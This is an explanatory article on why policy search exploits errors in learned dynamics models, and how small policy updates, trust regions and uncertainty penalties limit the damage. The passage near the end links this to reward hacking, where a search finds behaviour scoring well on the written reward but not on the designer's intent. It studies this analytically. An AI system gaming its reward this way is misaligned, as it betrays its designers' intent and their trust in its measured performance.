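# Small policy updates and model uncertainty as safeguards against model error in model-based policy search

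## Why a learned model misjudges unfamiliar policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns from experience how to collect reward. At each moment the agent is in some state (for a robot, its joint angles and speeds and the positions of nearby objects) and chooses an action, such as a motor command. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward, a number for how good or bad the designer considers the outcome. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a formula or a neural network with adjustable parameters, and learning consists of adjusting them.

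The return of a policy is the total reward that it collects. Later rewards usually count for less, and chance may affect both the actions and their results, so the quantity to maximise is an average:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at each step, r is the reward, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

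One can measure a policy's return by running it, but Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters (2013) note in *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* that each trial on a robot typically needs some human supervision and that trials wear out the hardware. Model-based policy search reduces the number of trials by learning a dynamics model (also called a world model), which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. The agent then improves its policy on rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions simulated in the model. Each policy therefore has a true return, which it would collect in the environment, and a predicted return, which it collects in the model.

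The predicted return is least reliable for policies unlike those that produced the data, and a search for high predicted return tends to lead to such policies. One safeguard is to change the policy in small steps and keep each step only if it improves the estimated performance. Another is to account for the model's uncertainty about a policy when scoring it.

### The search loop

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, write out the plain form of the loop, without any safeguard:

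1. Run the current policy in the real environment and add what happens to the data set.
2. Fit the dynamics model to all the data so far.
3. Simulate rollouts of the policy in the model and adjust the policy's parameters to raise the predicted return. Repeat until the predicted return stops rising.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy, and finish when the policy performs well in the real environment.

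Their model is a neural network that predicts the change in state and is trained to minimise the average squared error of its one-step predictions. They assume the reward function is known, so any error in the predicted return comes from wrongly predicted states.

Step 3 uses no real trials, which is both the method's attraction and its weakness. The search can make as many updates as computing time allows, but the data do not change. They describe what happened under the data-collecting policy, which the agent ran in step 1 (after several rounds, a mixture of such policies). Each update adds to the policy shift, the distance between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the old.

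### Why held-out data give no protection

The usual way to check a learned predictor is to measure its error on data held out of training. For a dynamics model, a low error on these data may be only weak evidence that the model is accurate for the policy that the search will choose.

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the reason explicit in their definition of model error:

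ℓ(M̂, μ) = average, over state–action pairs drawn from μ, of D_KL( P(·|s,a), P̂(·|s,a) )

P gives the true probabilities of the next state, P̂ gives the model's, and the KL divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. μ describes how often each state-action pair occurs, and the model's error depends on it. The training and held-out data both follow the μ of the policy that collected them. But the accuracy of the return predicted for a new policy depends on the model's error under that policy's μ, and the held-out data contain few or no examples of the situations that only the new policy commonly reaches.

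If the model were nearly right for every state and action, predicted return would be close to true return for every policy, and this problem would not arise. But learning such a model requires data from across the state and action space. Rajeswaran and colleagues consider collecting that data often impossible and sometimes undesirable. For example, teaching a car to stay on the road should not require recording it as it tumbles and crashes in different ways.

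A learned model's error for an unfamiliar policy may be large, and the search tends to select policies whose performance the model overestimates. This happens even if the model's errors about unfamiliar policies are as often too low as too high, because the search keeps policies with high predicted performance and discards the rest. A more thorough search makes the problem worse because it examines more candidates and so is more likely to find one with a large overestimate.

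Deisenroth and colleagues report in their survey that learned models of robots sometimes contain negative masses or negative friction, and that policy search algorithms often exploit these errors. Negative friction would speed up a moving joint instead of slowing it down, so a policy that relied on it would get motion without motor effort in simulation but not on the real robot.

Rollouts make the problem worse because a small error in the first predicted state means that the second prediction starts from a slightly wrong state, and after enough steps the simulation may reach states that the real system never visited. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, observe that long-term predictions often leave the range of the training data in this way and become essentially arbitrary. A deterministic model outputs only a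 single next state, so nothing in its output shows that this has happened.

Kurutach and colleagues treat the problem as a form of overfitting but argue that the usual remedies are not enough. Regularisation and cross-validation help a predictor on new cases from the same distribution as the old ones, but policy optimisation leaves that distribution. The researchers also considered stopping the policy search when the predicted return from a held-out set of starting states no longer rises. This helped only in part, because the same model still computed the returns and its errors recurred from the held-out states.

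### From amplified error to "model exploitation"

Engineers ran into this problem well before deep learning. *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) describes much the same loop (operate, fit a model, compute a policy, operate again) for systems that must not fail while they learn. Schneider used a simulated cart that had to travel quickly to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it. A simple linear controller managed this from a distance of 10. He then fitted a more flexible model to 50 data points and computed the policy that would be best if the model were correct. That policy succeeded from a distance of 12 but crashed from farther away. He attributed the failure to the planned path, which went far from the data.

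Schneider's cautious version averaged over the outcomes that the model considered possible, instead of relying on a single prediction. From a distance of 17, it reached the target without dropping the pole. Its cost fell from 12,393 on the first trial to 6,270 on the third, as new data made it less cautious. This is one simulated task, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it. Schneider's general point, which has lasted, is that when a model guides a search, estimating its uncertainty where data are missing matters at least as much as accuracy where data are plentiful.

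A year later, Atkeson stated outright in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that planners amplify modelling error because "the planning process seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost". He was teaching a robot arm to swing up a pendulum held in its hand, using a model built from stored examples of earlier movements. A planner that had to follow this model exactly did not work at all, so Atkeson let the plan depart from the model's predictions, with an adjustable penalty for doing so. When the penalty was zero, the model had no influence and learning failed, and when it was too high, planning failed. The robot succeeded on its third attempt over a wide range of penalties in between.

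For some years this problem was commonly called "model bias". Kurutach and colleagues trace the observation to Schneider, to Atkeson and Santamaría's *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997), and to later work by Deisenroth and Rasmussen, although Schneider's 1996 paper describes the failure without using the term. The term has always been used loosely. AIhub's *Model based reinforcement learning theory and practice* (2020) applies it to any distortion caused by replacing the true dynamics with a learned approximation, whether or not a search has exploited it.

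"Model exploitation" is the narrower and more recent term. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) finds no single origin for it. Writers had long described policies as "exploiting" a model's weak regions, and the fixed phrase became established after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. It usually means that the search settles on a policy because the model wrongly predicts a high return for it. The 2026 paper's formal definition is weaker. It calls a model exploitable if some policy π has a higher true return than another policy π′ but a lower predicted return, even if no search would ever find the pair.

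### A policy that is a single number

An invented example shows what the two safeguards can do. Each policy is a single number t, and its true return is 1 − (t − 1)². The agent starts at t = 0, where the return is 0. The best policy is t = 1, where the return is 1. Past t = 1, the return falls at an increasing rate.

All the agent's data come from policies near t = 0. Suppose the model learned from these data is exactly right up to t = 2. Its predicted return then rises in a straight line to a false peak of 3 at t = 5 and falls at the same rate afterward. The table also lists a second faulty model, which is right only up to t = 1 and then rises steadily to the same false peak. The table's last column is for the uncertainty penalty, explained below.

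| t | True return | Predicted, model with a dip | Predicted, model without a dip | Model with a dip, less a penalty of 0.6t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −8 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| 5 | −15 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Neither model would show any error on held-out data from around t = 0. But a search over all values of t selects t = 5 with either model, where the predicted return is 3 and the actual return is −15.

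If the search moves in steps of 0.25 and keeps a step only when the predicted return rises, then in the model with a dip the predicted return goes from 0 to 0.44, 0.75, 0.94 and 1. The next step, to t = 1.25, would lower it to 0.94, so the search stops at t = 1, which happens to be the best policy. The model still has the false peak, but the nearest policies with a higher predicted return than at t = 1 lie beyond t = 3, too far to reach in a step of 0.25.

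The acceptance test (the rule that estimated performance must rise) is not enough by itself, because an update that exploits the model's error also looks like an improvement. A direct jump from t = 0 to t = 5 passes the test, with a predicted gain of 3. Even moderate steps can fail. With steps of 1.9, the search goes from 0 to 1.9, 3.8 and then 5.7, and the predicted return rises each time, from 0 to 0.19, 1.8 and 2.3, but the true return at the end is about −21. Small steps also need the test, because without it the search could move down through the dip in predicted return and up the other side.

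Checking a policy against several models is a stricter test than checking it against one. Kurutach and colleagues train an ensemble, several models fitted to the same data, and check after every five updates how many predict an improvement. The search continues as long as more than 70% do, with a little tolerance for a temporary drop. A false peak that appears in only a few of the models would fail this test. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so a false peak that appears in nearly all of them would still pass.

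In the model without a dip, small steps do not keep the search away from the false peak. The predicted return rises all the way from t = 0 to t = 5, so the search accepts every step of 0.25 and ends at the same return of −15 that the global search reached in one jump. Small steps can still help the agent detect the error early if it runs its policy after each one. At t = 1.25, it learns that the true return is 0.94, where the model predicted about 1.13. By then it has lost only 0.06 compared with the best policy, whereas an agent that jumps to t = 5 loses 16 points before it discovers the error. Rajeswaran and colleagues treat conservative policy changes and gathering new data as two different answers to the same problem, but in this case the agent needs both.

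*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that essentially every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies wrongly, so false slopes of this sort are common. The proof compares the direction of change that raises the true return fastest at a given policy with the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. Unless the two coincide, some small change raises the predicted return and lowers the true one. If they coincide everywhere, the model ranks all policies correctly. The theorem covers any set of policies that includes a complete neighbourhood of some policy, however small, so it normally applies within a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and it does not bound how much true return is lost through a wrong ranking. Short steps help mainly because this loss is small over a very short step.

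The other safeguard is an uncertainty penalty, an amount subtracted from the predicted reward that is larger where the model is less certain. For simplicity, this example subtracts it from the return. The predicted return is 2 points higher at the false peak, t = 5, than at t = 1, so the penalty must be over 2 points larger at t = 5 to remove that advantage. A penalty of 0.6t is enough, because it subtracts 3 points at t = 5 and 0.6 at t = 1. A search over all values of t then chooses t = 0.7, where the true return is 0.91. The penalty also works on the model without a dip, where small steps failed, because the false slope rises by only 0.5 per unit of t and the penalty subtracts 0.6.

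The penalty has to be about the right size. If it is 0.4t, the false peak at t = 5 still scores 1, while the best score near t = 1 is 0.64, so a search over all values again chooses t = 5. A search in steps of 0.25 on the model with a dip would still stop safely at t = 0.75. If the penalty is 2t or more, the agent never leaves t = 0. The penalty also works only if the model is less certain at t = 5 than at t = 1, which may not be the case, because a model can be both certain and wrong.

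Caution can also keep the search from reaching a distant peak that is real. Suppose the true return at t = 5 were 3 and the dip before it were also real. The search in small steps would still stop at t = 1 and give up 2 points, and the search with the penalty of 0.6t would pass over the better policy just as it passed over the false peak. More data from around t = 1 would not help, since they would only confirm that the return falls on either side. To find the real peak, the agent has to try a policy that looks worse or riskier than its current one because it may learn something useful. Control theorists call this probing, and Schneider deliberately left it out of his algorithm. He had in mind production lines, whose managers would like a faster process but cannot risk losing much output to get it.

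## What theory guarantees for small, tested policy updates

The earliest guarantee for small policy updates comes from Kakade and Langford (2002). *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* derives how far an agent can safely move its policy when it estimates how good each action is from real trials, without a learned dynamics model. Proofs for learned models follow the same pattern and add a term for the model's error. They show that a small step limits how much an update can reduce the true return. Guaranteeing an improvement takes much stronger assumptions.

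### Conservative policy iteration

The agent estimates the advantage of each action, which is the extra return it can expect from taking the action once and then going back to its current policy. An obvious update switches, in every state, to the action with the largest estimated advantage. This never lowers the return if the estimates are exact. But if the agent's estimates of state values are off by up to 0.1, the new policy's return can be up to 1.8 lower than the old one's at γ = 0.9.

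An advantage measures the effect of departing from the current policy for a single action, but an agent that departs from it in every state soon reaches states it used to visit rarely. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that value estimates made for one policy are useful for evaluating another when the two visit similar states, as similar policies do.

Kakade and Langford therefore move only part of the way towards a candidate policy π′:

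π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

At each step, the agent follows the candidate policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let A be the average advantage of the candidate's actions in the states that the old policy visits. The agent stays in those states until it first takes one of the candidate's actions. For small α, the chance that it has done so by step t is about αt. The expected gain is proportional to α. The possible loss from unfamiliar states is proportional to α², because the agent must take one candidate action to reach such a state and another to act badly there. So if A is positive, the gain outweighs the loss for a small enough α.

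They multiply every return by 1 − γ, so that returns lie between 0 and the largest reward R, and show that a step size of α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) then guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). For example, if R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, then α is 0.0025. The agent follows the candidate in one decision out of 400, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The full algorithm, conservative policy iteration, tests each update before accepting it. The agent runs enough real trials to estimate A to within ε/3, and it updates only if the estimate is at least 2ε/3. The true A is then at least ε/3, so each update raises the return by at least ε²/(72R). Since returns cannot exceed R, the agent stops after at most 72R²/ε² updates. These guarantees hold only with high probability, because an unlucky set of trials can put an estimate off by more than ε/3.

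The estimated advantages need to be accurate only on average over the states the current policy visits, and this can be checked with data from that policy. In those states, though, they must be accurate for every action, including actions the policy seldom takes.

The agent may still stop far short of the best policy. It stops when no candidate has a sizeable advantage, averaged over the states the agent visits, even if a much better policy would visit other states. The real but distant peak in the one-number example was a case of this. Kakade and Langford's remedy is to start trials from widely spread states. They assume the agent can do this, which is easy in a simulator but often hard on a robot.

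Later work extends the mixture update to agents that can only approximate the values of states and actions. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025), a policy's estimated values never exceed its true values.

### Trust regions

Mixtures are awkward in practice because an agent that mixes neural networks has to keep all the old ones. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), by Schulman and colleagues, extends the guarantee to any policy that chooses its actions with some randomness, replacing α with a distance between the old and new policies. The proof uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If two policies are 0.01 apart in some state, one can pair up their random choices so that they choose different actions only 1% of the time, much as a mixture with α = 0.01 would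 depart from the old policy 1% of the time.

The practical algorithm maximises the estimated gain subject to a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between the policies by the square root of half their KL divergence. A KL limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the average total variation distance to at most about 0.07.

This algorithm no longer has the full guarantee, because the proof requires a limit on the policy change in every state and the algorithm only limits the average change over the states that the old policy visits. A policy could change completely in a rarely visited state and barely affect that average. The same substitution is still common. For example, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the bound to language models trained on rewards that a program can verify. Its theory limits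 the largest divergence over all prompts, but its algorithm limits the average over a batch.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) give a weaker guarantee, that the true return can fall by no more than an amount that depends on the update limit. Both start from the fact that leaving the policy unchanged is always within the limit and has an estimated gain of zero, so the best update within the limit has an estimated gain of at least zero. *Constrained Policy Optimization* adds that trust-region steps usually improve the policy in practice, though the proof does not guarantee this.

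### A return bound for learned models

In these proofs the agent estimates the gain from real trials. In model-based policy search the estimate comes from the model, whose errors the proof must also cover. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, prove that the true return J(π) of a new policy is at least its predicted return Ĵ(π) minus a penalty:

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − C, where C = 2γr(e + 2p)/(1 − γ)² + 4rp/(1 − γ)

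Here r is the largest reward. To get the model error e, take the total variation distance between the true and predicted outcomes of a step and average it over the states that the data-collecting policy visits at each time step; e is the largest of these averages. The policy shift p is the total variation distance between the new policy's action probabilities and the data-collecting policy's, in the state where that distance is largest.

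The proof compares two runs step by step. Suppose the chance that they diverge at any one step is at most d. After t steps, the chance that they have diverged is at most td, so their state distributions differ by at most td. The actions at that step add at most p to this difference. Summing the largest possible discounted reward differences over all steps bounds the difference in return by 2γrd/(1 − γ)² + 2rp/(1 − γ).

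Janner and colleagues apply this result twice, using the true return of the data-collecting policy as an intermediate point. They first compare the new policy with the data-collecting policy in the real environment, where only the actions can differ, so d = p. They then compare the data-collecting policy in the real environment with the new policy in the model, where the dynamics can also differ, so d = e + p. Adding the two differences gives C. Using the intermediate point lets them use an error measured on old data, because the comparison that involves the model is made over the states that the data-collecting policy visits.

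Combining the terms in p gives C = (2γre + 4rp)/(1 − γ)². C grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The table shows some values for r = 1.

| γ | Model error e | Policy shift p | Penalty C | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 10 |
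| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 598 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 198 | 100 |

At γ = 0.99 the penalty is larger than any possible return, so the bound rules nothing out. This is partly because the proof does not cap td at 1, the maximum total variation distance. With d = 0.02, td passes 1 after 50 steps and continues to grow.

At γ = 0.9, the penalty is 1.8 even for the old policy, which collected the data, because one-step errors build up along a rollout. If the model makes no errors on the old data but the policy shifts by 0.01, the penalty is 4.0. The proof assumes nothing about what the model predicts for actions the old policy would not have taken, so it must allow for the worst possible predictions there. Janner and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, and their measurements of how model error grows with policy shift support this view.

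They conclude that an update is sure to raise the true return if it raises the predicted return by more than C, and note that there may be no such update. Their proof implies that there never is one. With γ = 0.9 and e = p = 0.01, the comparison in the real environment implies that the new policy's true return is at most 2.0 below the old policy's. The comparison with the model implies that the new policy's predicted return is at most 3.8 above the old policy's true return. The penalty is the sum of these two amounts, 5.8. Subtracting it from the new policy's predicted return therefore always gives a value at least 2.0 below the old policy's true return, so the bound cannot show that the new policy is better. The same is true for other values, because a policy shift of p can raise the predicted return by at most 2rp/(1 − γ)², and C contains twice that amount.

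The bound is therefore not useful as a threshold for accepting updates. But the proof does show that a shift of p can lower the true return by at most 2rp/(1 − γ)², whatever the model predicted. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, a shift of p = 0.01 can lower the return by at most 2, out of a maximum of 10. At γ = 0.99, p must be ten times smaller, 0.001, to limit the possible loss to the same fraction, 20 out of 100.

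### When a short rollout is worth its error

Model errors have less time to build up in a short rollout. Janner and colleagues extend their analysis to branched rollouts, which start from a state the old policy reached in the real environment and run for only k steps in the model. When only the model's error on old data is known, the penalty is smallest at k = 0, where the agent does not use the model. With γ = 0.9 and e = p = 0.01, the penalty is 2.4 for k = 0, 2.8 for k = 1 and 4.6 for k = 5.

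The result changes if one knows the model's error under the new policy, e′. The penalty is then

2rpγᵏ/(1 − γ)² + 2rke′/(1 − γ)

As the rollout gets longer, the first term, the penalty for starting from the old policy's states, shrinks, while the second, the penalty for model error, grows. Adding one step to a k-step rollout lowers the total penalty as long as e′ is smaller than pγᵏ, so the model is worth using for at least one step if its error under the new policy is smaller than the policy shift. With p = 0.01, e′ = 0.005 and γ = 0.9, the best length is 7 steps, which lowers the penalty from 2.0 with no rollout to about 1.7.

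In practice, e′ is hard to measure because it is the model's error under a policy the agent has not yet run. Ordinary training keeps the error low on data from earlier policies, so Janner and colleagues had to estimate e′ by measuring how fast the error rises as the policy moves away from those earlier policies.

### Why a predicted gain contains two errors

A search normally compares the predicted return of a new policy with the predicted return of the old one, and both predictions can be wrong. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

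J(new) − J(old) ≥ [Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(old)] − |J(new) − Ĵ(new)| − |J(old) − Ĵ(old)|

A predicted gain guarantees a true gain only if it is larger than the sum of the model's errors on the old and new policies. Suppose the old policy's true return is 5.0 and the model predicts 4.5, while the new policy's true return is 4.6 and the model predicts 5.4. The predicted gain is 0.9, but the true return falls by 0.4 because the model underestimates the old policy's return by 0.5 and overestimates the new policy's by 0.8.

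Janner and colleagues' penalties bound both errors. With γ = 0.9 and e = p = 0.01, the new policy's predicted return can be off by up to 5.8 and the old policy's by up to 1.8, so the predicted gain would have to exceed 7.6 to guarantee a real improvement. As shown above, a policy shift of 0.01 can produce a predicted gain of at most 2.0.

This is the worst case, in which the model overestimates one policy and underestimates the other. If it overestimates both by the same amount, the errors cancel and the predicted gain is exact. Similar policies visit similar states, so the model's errors on them are often similar too. This is a reason to expect small steps to work better than the bounds imply.

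The agent can avoid the prediction error for the old policy by using the return it measured when it ran that policy. But then an error shared by both policies' predictions no longer cancels. If the model overestimates every policy's return by 1, comparing two predictions ranks the policies correctly, but an agent that compares the new policy's predicted return with the old policy's measured return would accept a policy whose true return is up to 1 lower.

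Fröhlich and colleagues instead correct the model with recorded data. They take a recorded rollout of the old policy and use the model only to predict how the next state would change if the state and action were different:

next state = recorded next state + model's prediction for the new state and action − model's prediction for the recorded state and action

If the agent repeats the recorded actions, the two model predictions cancel and the rollout reproduces the data exactly, however inaccurate the model is. With enough recorded rollouts, the error for the old policy disappears, leaving the error for the new policy, which depends on how well the model generalises to actions the old policy did not take.

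### A guarantee of steady improvement

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, obtain a true guarantee of improvement by choosing the policy and the model together. Each pair of policy and model has a score, the policy's return predicted by that model minus a penalty for the model's error. The penalty must satisfy three conditions:

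1. For every policy within a set distance of the data-collecting policy, the score is no higher than the policy's true return.
2. If the model is exactly right, the penalty is zero.
3. The agent can estimate the penalty from data that it already has, without running each candidate policy.

In each round the agent runs its current policy, then picks the policy and model with the highest score within the distance limit. The new policy collects the next round's data, and the next distance limit is measured from it.

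Suppose the true dynamics are among the models the agent can choose. The agent could then keep the old policy and choose the true dynamics, and by the second condition, the score of this pair equals the old policy's true return. The pair the agent picks scores at least as high, and by the first condition, the new policy's true return is at least that score. So the true return never falls from one round to the next. Luo and colleagues also prove that it converges to the return of a local maximum, a policy that no nearby policy beats. The error for the old policy does not appear in this argument because the comparison is with a pair whose score is exact, even though the agent cannot tell which pair that is.

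The guarantee depends on two demanding assumptions. The agent must find the highest-scoring pair, which no known method ensures for neural networks, and the set of models must include the true dynamics. Luo and colleagues list removing the second assumption as an open problem. If the nearest available model has a penalty of 0.5 for the old policy, the guarantee no longer rules out a fall in true return. The model may underestimate the old policy's return by 0.5, and the penalty subtracts another 0.5, so true return could fall by up to 1 point in a round.

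Another difficulty is the penalty itself. One version that Luo and colleagues propose measures a prediction error by its effect on return, so an error that makes no difference to later rewards costs nothing. It is the sum of two terms:

penalty = κ × (average error on the old policy's states) + κ² × (distance limit) × (largest error in any state), where κ = γ/(1 − γ)

The agent can estimate the average error from its data, but not the largest error, which may occur in a state it has never visited. Luo and colleagues argue that the largest error matters less because the distance limit can be small. How small it must be depends on the horizon. At γ = 0.99, κ is 99, so with a distance limit of 0.01 the average error has a weight of 99 and the largest error a weight of 98. The limit would have to be far below 0.01 for the largest error to be negligible.

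Their practical algorithm drops the distance limit, because they found the model accurate enough for policies fairly near the current one. It also stops choosing the model for its high predicted return, because doing so had made training unstable. The theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm they tested. Janner and colleagues also do not limit how far the policy moves, and rely on short rollouts instead.

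The theorem does not limit how much the model changes between rounds. In practice, a refitted model may rank policies quite differently from the previous one, and the policy then changes a lot in response. Ji and colleagues argue in *When to Update Your Model* (2022) that earlier bounds ignore this effect and that drastic model updates can lower the true return. They derive a condition for steady improvement that also limits the change in the model, and their algorithm decides when to refit the model instead of following a fixed schedule.

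### How small steps add up

A trust region limits the size of each update, but an agent may make hundreds of updates in the model before it collects new data. The bounds depend on how far the current policy is from the one that collected the data, and ten updates of 0.01 in the same direction can move the policy by 0.1.

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, as before, Janner and colleagues' penalty starts at 1.8 and rises by 4 with each update of 0.01. After the third update it is 13.8, which exceeds the largest possible return of 10. The limit on the loss of true return rises by 2 with each update and reaches 10 after the fifth.

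KL divergence can grow even faster. Many robot policies add normally distributed noise to a chosen action. If the amount of noise stays the same, the KL divergence between two such policies is proportional to the square of the distance between their chosen actions. Ten equal steps in one direction therefore produce 100 times the divergence of one step, so ten updates that each stay within a limit of 0.01 can move the policy to a divergence of 1 from where it started.

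A trust region protects against model error only if it stays centred on the data-collecting policy until new data arrive. Luo and colleagues' theorem uses a trust region of this kind, but their practical algorithm runs trust region policy optimization inside the model, which limits each update relative to the policy just before it. This keeps individual updates stable but does not bound the total change in the policy over a round.

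The agent can return the shift to zero only by collecting fresh data with its new policy, which makes that policy the data-collecting policy. The penalty then returns to 1.8, provided that the refitted model's error is again 0.01 on the new policy's states. Reaching that error may take many trials if the policy has moved to states where the dynamics are harder to predict, and a low error on old data does not satisfy the condition. Running the policy also lets the agent measure the policy's true return and undo an update that made things worse. An agent that learns from a fixed data set can neither reset the shift nor test its updates this way.

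A drawback of these limits is that they restrict the policy just as much when the model is nearly perfect as when it is poor, because distance from the data-collecting policy is only a rough indication of where the model is wrong.

### Wrong rankings and the safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every neighbourhood of policies, however small, contains a pair that the model ranks wrongly, so even a very tight limit on distance does not remove every mistake. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases in which every policy has the same return under the model or under the true dynamics. The result also holds among only policies with near-optimal return, or only nearly deterministic policies. The theorem does not cover finite lists of policies, but the paper gives no general condition under which an imperfect model would rank such a list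 correctly.

The theorem does not show that the current policy and the search's proposed update form one of the wrongly ranked pairs. Suppose that, at the current policy, the direction in which the predicted return rises fastest is 10° away from the direction in which the true return rises fastest. About 6% (10 out of 180) of the directions that raise the predicted return then lower the true return. But a short step in the steepest predicted direction raises the true return at 98% of the best possible rate. Such a step would lower the true return only if the angle were more than 90°.

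The angle can change during the search. In the one-number example with the model that has no dip, it went from 0° to 180° at t = 1.

Small mistakes in ranking may not matter, so the paper also considers a tolerance, q. A mistake counts only if one policy's true return is better by more than q while the other's predicted return is better by more than q. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such mistake is possible if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

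H = [ (1 + q) + √( (1 − q)² + 4q/m ) ] / 2

The model's error, m, is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions over all states and actions. With q = 1 and m = 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11, which corresponds to γ of about 0.91. The paper calls H the safe horizon. It applies to every set of policies, so it requires no limit on policy shift. An example in the paper shows that a longer horizon is not safe in general.

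The formula comes from an exact worst-case limit on the error in a policy's predicted return. With m = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, that error is at most 1. An accepted update can still lose more than 1 point, because the errors in the old and new policies' predictions can add up. If the old policy's prediction is 1 too low and the new policy's is 1 too high, an update with a predicted gain of 0.1 lowers the true return by 1.9. To be sure of an improvement, the agent still needs a predicted gain of more than 2.

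A simpler, slightly stricter rule is that the effective horizon must be less than √(q/m), which gives a limit of 10 instead of 11 in the example. At an effective horizon of 100, the same tolerance requires a model error of about 0.0001, 100 times smaller than in the example.

The safe horizon is hard to use because m is the model's largest error over all states and actions, which the agent cannot measure from held-out data. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one state, m rises to 1, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 falls to 2 steps. Janner and colleagues' bound needs only an average error on old data, which the agent can measure, but it adds a penalty that grows with policy shift.

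The paper also connects a model's wrong rankings to reward hacking, in which a search finds a policy that scores well on the reward function as written but poorly on what the designer intended. It defines reward hacking the same way as model exploitation, except that the two measures of return differ in their rewards instead of their dynamics.

Whenever a faulty model ranks two policies wrongly, there is a faulty reward function that ranks them wrongly in the true environment. It rewards each state and action according to how much more often the overrated policy visits it than the other policy does. However, a faulty reward function can cause some ranking errors that a faulty model cannot. Suppose a designer wants a robot to press button 1, but the reward function rewards pressing button 2, and so wrongly ranks a policy that always presses button 2 above one that always presses button 1.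 With the correct reward function, no dynamics model could cause that error, because the reward depends only on which button the robot presses, not on the states the model predicts.

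## How model uncertainty changes the score of unfamiliar policies

If a model estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is, a policy's score can depend on that uncertainty instead of on policy shift. Two policies equally far from the data-collecting policy may then get very different scores.

The relevant uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent collects more. Noise in the environment, such as a wheel slipping at random on gravel, remains no matter how much data the agent has.

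### The variance of a Gaussian process

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) uses a Gaussian process as its dynamics model to predict the change in state from the current state and action. A Gaussian process starts with a wide range of possible functions in which similar inputs give similar outputs, then rules out those that pass too far from the observed data. At any input, the prediction is the average of the remaining functions, and their variance measures how much they differ.

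A formula defines how similar two inputs are:

k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

The length-scale ℓ sets how far the influence of an observation reaches. Suppose there is a single observation at x₀, the variance before any data is 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. The variance at another input x is then

variance = 1 − k(x, x₀)² / 1.01

| Distance from the observation | Variance, length-scale 1 | Variance, length-scale 3 |
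|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a given length-scale, the variance depends on where the observations are, not on their values. Ten observations at x₀ instead of one would lower the variance there from 0.01 to 0.001, but at distance 1 they would lower it only from 0.636 to 0.632. Running the same policy repeatedly therefore does little to reduce the uncertainty about a different one.

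The variance cannot exceed 1, its value before any data. With a length-scale of 1, a policy that goes 3 units away from the data looks just as uncertain as one that goes 30 units away. A penalty proportional to the variance therefore has a maximum, and a false peak far enough above that maximum remains after the penalty is subtracted.

Suppose the penalty in the one-number example is three times the variance instead of 0.6t, with one observation at t = 0 and a length-scale of 1. At the false peak the penalty is 3, enough to cancel the predicted return. But the penalty is already 1.9 at t = 1, so the search stops at about t = 0.27. The true return there is a little under 0.5, compared with 0.91 under the 0.6t penalty. A higher false peak would need a heavier penalty, which would keep the agent even closer to its starting point.

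Far from the data, the predicted change in state returns to zero, so the model predicts that the system will stay where it is. This avoids wild extrapolation, but the prediction can still be too optimistic. For example, if a pole is upright in a state without data, the model predicts on average that it will stay upright.

PILCO chooses the length-scale that best explains the observations. If the real system changes slowly where there are data and abruptly elsewhere, the fitted length-scale is too long, and the predicted variance away from the data is too low. In the table's last column, a length-scale of 3 gives a variance of 0.37 at distance 2, when the right value might be 0.98.

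### Disagreement in an ensemble

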